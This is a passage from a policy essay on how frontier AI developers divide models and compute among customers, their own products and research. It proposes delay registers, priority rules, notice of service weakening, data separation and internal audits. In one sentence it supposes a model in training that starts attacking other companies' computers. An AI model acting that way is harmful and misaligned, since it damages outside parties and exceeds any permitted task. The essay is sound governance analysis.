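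Of the reasons a company could give for withholding a model, safety is the most likely to make the rule ineffective. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that their companies' strongest models are too unsafe to release, so an honest safety delay could last indefinitely. A company that wanted to keep a profitable model to itself could give the same reason. Under the renewal rule, a company citing safety would have to state every 60 days what danger it is worried about, which test or safeguard it is waiting for, and how much progress has been made on it. It could give sensitive details only to an auditor. Nothing would force it to release the model, but a company that had done none of the work would find it hard to keep submitting the same explanation six times a year.

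Ramzanali and Rajan give two examples of legitimate throttling, against spammers and against attacks that flood a service with requests. Restrictions like these apply to particular accounts and usually end quickly, so the developer only needs to log them. If it restricts a whole field, such as biology, it needs to publish the reason and should apply the restriction to its own commercial teams too, unless they pass the same vetting as outsiders. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei similarly wants governments to follow a defined process when they decide to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

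A register could also push developers to release models too early. If journalists ranked companies by their lags, a company that tested a model for 60 days would look worse than one that tested for 20. The policy should therefore set no maximum lag, and the register should count days of safety work separately from other days. This would create much less pressure than Patel's rule, which bars a company from using a model for research until it has released it. But some pressure would remain, because customers who can see a long wait will complain about it whatever the reason.

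### What counts as research

Anthropic already has to classify its projects, because its 14-day waiting period applies only to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted by Häggström).

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the June controversy, asks what counts as frontier model development and where other AI research, including much safety research, begins. The boundary isn't obvious. For example, a better automatic grader of a model's answers could make the next model both more honest and better at mathematics.

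One solution is to hold staff to the definition that the developer uses for customers. If Anthropic's written rule on frontier development would stop a customer from getting Fable 5's help with a project, the same project inside Anthropic would count as capability research. Anthropic would then have a reason not to define frontier development too broadly, since a broad definition would put more of its own work under the 14-day wait. The comparison should use the written definition rather than what the classifier blocks, because the classifier can raise false alarms. Goldman reports that when Anthropic made its safeguard visible, it warned users that they might see more of them.

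A developer should classify each project before giving it chips, for the same reason that an asset manager writes an allocation statement before placing an order. Otherwise, a team could wait to see which class had spare capacity that week and then claim that its work belonged there. A project that serves two purposes should fall under the stricter rule.

### A shortage in numbers

Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity. Customers with contracts request 60, the developer's own products request 25 and its researchers request 30, for a total of 115. The table shows three ways to handle the shortfall of 15. In the last two rows, the other two groups split what remains after the favored group's share, in proportion to their requests.

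| Rule | Contracted customers (asked for 60) | Own products (asked for 25) | Research (asked for 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 52.2 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Customers first | 60 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Research first | 49.4 | 20.6 | 30 |

Pro rata allocation rewards asking for more, even though it looks neutral because everyone gets 87% of what they asked for. If the researchers double their request to 60 units, they get 41.4, and the customers' allocation drops from 52.2 to 41.4 even though the customers' needs haven't changed. Customers are less likely than researchers to exaggerate their needs if they have to pay for the capacity they reserve.

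Once customers come first, researchers who double their request take capacity only from the company's own products, which fall from 18.2 to 11.8 units, while customers keep their 60. Each contract the developer oversells also leaves less for its own research, so it might sign fewer contracts or charge more for them. But the rule also gives internal teams a reason to become customers. If the coding-tool team signed an internal contract, it would get its full 25 units, and research would be left with 15. The policy should therefore say that a developer's own teams can't be contracted customers.

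If research comes first, teams gain by calling their work research. Suppose the product team relabels 10 of its 25 requested units as research. Research now takes 40 units, and the other 60 cover 80% of the remaining requests. The product team gets 22 units in total instead of 20.6, and customers get 48 instead of 49.4. The change is small, but the product team gives up nothing to make it, and every other team can do the same.

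The developer could avoid most of these problems by combining three rules. It would guarantee each contracted customer a minimum, fix research's share in advance, and put its own products in the same queue as all other requests. Suppose the guaranteed minimums add up to 40 of the 60 units that customers want, and the developer reserves 25 units for research. That leaves 35 units to cover the other 20 that customers want and the 25 that the developer wants for its products, so the developer can fill about 78% of each request in the queue. Customers end up with 55.6 units, the developer's products with 19.4 and research with 25.

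Researchers gain nothing by asking for more than their reserve, and customers have a reason to contract for the capacity they can't do without. The developer can still choose a large reserve, but with 40 units promised to customers, it can't reserve more than 60 without breaking its contracts. It would also have to announce the reserve early enough for customers to go elsewhere. A month's notice of any change would be reasonable for customers who can switch models with some work.

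Sam Altman's August 2025 list, which The Stack reproduces, showed that a company can publish its order of priority and stay in business. If the list had included research, rivals would have learned a little about OpenAI's plans. They would learn less from a reserve stated as a range, such as 40% to 50% of capacity, and customers would still find it useful.

### When the service gets weaker

A notice clause has to cover two situations, because developers sometimes weaken a service on purpose and sometimes by accident.

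Anthropic deliberately hid a safeguard in Fable 5. The safeguard that replaced it openly switches users who ask for help with training frontier models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A notice of the switch doesn't have to explain what triggered it. The notice can help attackers probe the safeguard, but it also lets honest users know that they shouldn't judge their idea by the answer they got.

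The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 was partly deliberate and partly accidental. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze when the model thought for a long time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The company knew it was reducing the model's effort, so it could have told users that day. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers shorter. Combined with other changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. A duty to announce deliberate reductions wouldn't have covered the instruction unless Anthropic expected it to lower quality.

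The clause should therefore require notice before a deliberate reduction, and within a few days of confirming an accidental one. Deliberate reductions would include lowering the default effort, tightening usage limits and substituting a weaker model for the one the customer chose.

Anthropic has made a related promise before. After complaints about Claude's answers in August and September 2025, the company blamed three infrastructure bugs and said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, according to InfoQ (2025). This promise is stricter than a notice clause because it rules out such reductions. But it covers only quality, so Anthropic could still slow the service or tighten usage limits in a shortage. It also wouldn't prevent a change like the one in March 2026, if the purpose was to fix a frozen interface.

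### Keeping customers' data away from product teams

Ramzanali and Rajan's statute would bar a developer from using nonpublic information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. That is the right aim, but such use is hard to prove. If Anthropic launched a tool for dentists six months after a dental startup's requests to Claude had tripled, the startup couldn't show that the idea came from its data.

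Access is easier to check, because computers can log who opened which file. Brokers already restrict access to keep their trading desks from learning about customers' orders. An AI developer could bar anyone who can read customers' prompts, answers or account-level usage from working on a product that competes with those customers, and could require a six-month wait before they move to one. Product teams would see only totals that combine many customers.

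Customers have more reason to care about who at a developer can see their data now that they can't always stop the developer from keeping it. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, even for organizations that had previously been able to have nothing stored. Safety staff need those records to spot misuse spread over several requests, but a developer's drug-design team has no such need for them.

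The separation can't be complete. The finance department and the chief executive both know which customers are growing, and the chief executive also decides what to build. Even pooled totals would show that dentists were using more AI. The clause would stop a product manager from reading a competitor's prompts, which is the worst abuse, but the company could still see which markets are lucrative.

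### Exceptions, and who checks them

Any allocation policy needs exceptions. If a model in training starts attacking other companies' computers, the people investigating it should get chips at once, even if the published order puts others first. For each exception, the developer would record the time, the amount of capacity, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The approver shouldn't work for the head of research or for a product team. SMC Capital gave its compliance officer until an hour after markets opened the next morning to approve an exception, and an AI developer could use a similar deadline.

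The developer could publish how many exceptions it made each quarter and who benefited. If 34 of 40 exceptions moved capacity from customers to research, the counting test used on asset managers would rule out chance, but the cause could still be innocent, such as a run of safety incidents. An auditor would have to read the 34 explanations to find out.

Auditors could also check whether the logs are complete. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so its suppliers' invoices are an outside record of how much capacity it had. If the invoices total 100 units and the logs account for 92, someone used the other eight without recording the purpose.

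Internal auditors could check how a developer allocates its models and computing power. They examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, so their findings don't have to pass through the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies already have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses internal auditors in relation to catastrophic risk, so using them to check allocation extends its argument.

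Extending audits to cover allocation would be fairly easy. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model's behavior, audits of the systems around it, such as logs and access controls, and audits of governance, such as who can overrule whom. Audits of behavior cost the most, go out of date fastest and are most likely to delay a release. Allocation is mainly a matter of systems and governance, so auditing it would mostly avoid these problems.

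The paper compares three ways to staff the function. Employees know the company's systems and keep its secrets in-house, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent but needs access to sensitive information. The authors consider a mixture more flexible, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. For allocation, the insiders could examine the compute logs, while the outsiders could buy ordinary accounts and test the service as customers.

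Annual audits would be too slow on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, and its findings on the oldest might come a year after customers could have used them. Auditors could use software to check compute continuously, read the exceptions every quarter and review the policy itself once a year.

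An internal auditor can tell the board that the company broke its own policy, but probably not that the policy is unfair. The board may be happy for research to come first. Outsiders with a legal mandate would be more independent, and two proposals would create such roles for safety. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a draft federal bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give the auditors access to their records, staff and systems.

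People with that much access could confirm a register's dates in an afternoon. Their time is also limited, and missing a dangerous model would be much worse than missing a slow queue, so they shouldn't spend weeks timing API requests.

### Did the safety work fill the delay?

An auditor can use a register to compare lags by stated reason. If models delayed for safety wait 70 days when the developer has a competing business and 30 days when it doesn't, the difference needs an explanation. There may be a legitimate one. For example, a model unusually good at chemistry needs longer tests and is also worth more to a company that designs drugs.

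An auditor can avoid some of this problem by checking how the time in a single delay was spent. Suppose a developer holds back a model for 70 days and gives safety as the reason. According to its records, staff spent 50 days testing the model and building safeguards, and the safety team then approved it. The developer needs another reason for the last 20 days. It may have been waiting for chips, or its own product team may have wanted a head start. The auditor can ask for the messages from those 20 days, which is much less work than judging whether 50 days of testing was too long.

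However, the developer controls when testing ends, so it can stretch 30 days of work to 50. An auditor could check how many people worked on the tests each week and how much compute they used. If 40 people worked on safeguards in the first month and two in the second, the work was probably nearly finished by the start of the second month, although those two may have been solving the hardest problem.

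A developer also releases too few models for averages to be very informative. At one release every 110 days, collecting ten lags takes three years, and the company will have changed its testing methods several times by then. The comparison is most useful for choosing which delays to investigate.

### The same request through two doors

An auditor could check whether a developer favors its own product by sending identical requests through that product and through the API. Besanson and Celani's proposed test compares speed, but quality matters too, because a fast answer from a weakened model is worse than a slow one from the full model.

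Suppose the auditor picks 500 coding tasks that a computer can grade and sends each one through the developer's coding tool and through the API at about the same time, from the same region and with the same model. The tool solves 80% and the API 76%. Models don't give the same answer every time, so even if the developer treated both equally, a gap of at least four points in either direction would appear in about one in eight such tests. With 5,000 tasks, the same gap would appear by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

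A performance gap between a developer's own product and its API doesn't prove favoritism, even if the gap is too large to be chance. The product may differ in the software around the model. A coding tool, for example, adds its own instructions, gives the model tools and sets how hard it thinks. In March and April 2026, all the changes Anthropic made that worsened Claude Code were in this outer layer, and the API was unaffected. An auditor who compared the two that April might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was favoring its API customers.

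The auditor can reduce this problem by running two comparisons. The first would test the tool as customers get it, and the auditor should run it from ordinary paid accounts that the developer can't recognize. The second would remove the tool's outer layer and give the model the same instructions and settings through both routes, so any remaining gap must come from the servers or the model. The developer has to help with the second comparison, so its employees would know that an audit was under way.

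Server faults can distort both comparisons. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the 2025 bugs came from the infrastructure, including the systems that route requests. If one route had sent more requests to the faulty machines, its answers would have looked worse even without a commercial motive. Bugs usually get fixed, so the auditor should repeat the test for several weeks and check whether the gap always favors the same side.

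The auditor also shouldn't rely on the developer's own tests. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code complaints, neither its evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problem at first. Its employees may have used the tool differently from the customers who complained.

### What small developers could skip

A startup with 30 employees can't separate the people who see customers' data from the people who build products, because the same people do both jobs, and it can't easily pay an auditor. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company inventories them, but they don't estimate the amount. If the full policy cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 10% for one that takes in $20 million.

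California's revenue threshold of $500 million would be a sensible cutoff for the full policy. Below it, a developer could publish only its order of priority and its promise to give notice, which fit on a page and need no new staff. A small developer also has less power to harm its customers, who can usually find something at least as good elsewhere.

### Promise, contract or law?

Voluntary adoption would be quickest. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in the fall of 2026, and Anthropic was working with some before the end of November. A developer might also adopt an allocation policy for business reasons, because a bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the supplier that has told it what happens in a shortage. Once a developer publishes a promise, breaking it can count as deceiving customers, but the developer can withdraw the promise by publishing a new web page. Ramzanali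 and Rajan doubt that companies will accept real limits without pressure from policymakers, and point out that industries that police themselves often fail to uncover violations.

A contract is harder to withdraw than a policy. A large customer could demand a guaranteed minimum during shortages, 60 days' notice of a cutoff, and the right to send in an auditor. Windsurf got less than five days' notice. Contracts suit the priority clause particularly well, because only the customer knows which of its requests can't wait.

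Small customers can't bargain like this, and one customer's contract can also undermine another's. If a developer with 100 units of capacity promises first priority to customers who need 110, it can't meet all their needs. Private fund managers create a similar problem when they sign side letters with individual investors, who can't tell what the others have negotiated. Each customer should at least be able to learn how much capacity the developer has promised to everyone with the same or higher priority.

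Ramzanali and Rajan favor an act of Congress as the most direct route, and suggest that state attorneys general and private parties could enforce it. The FTC might write a rule under its existing powers, but they expect litigation because the rule would be the first of its kind in the modern era. Antitrust suits would have to deal with developers one at a time. States could pass their own versions of the law, as California did with broadband neutrality in 2018.

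A law makes most sense for the clauses that customers can't negotiate or check for themselves. The register's dates are the best candidate, since every developer has them but outsiders don't. A duty to announce deliberate reductions would protect subscribers who have no meaningful contract. The size of the research reserve is a poor subject for legislation because lawmakers would have to guess how valuable research is, and a number that was reasonable when they voted could be badly wrong by the time the law took effect.
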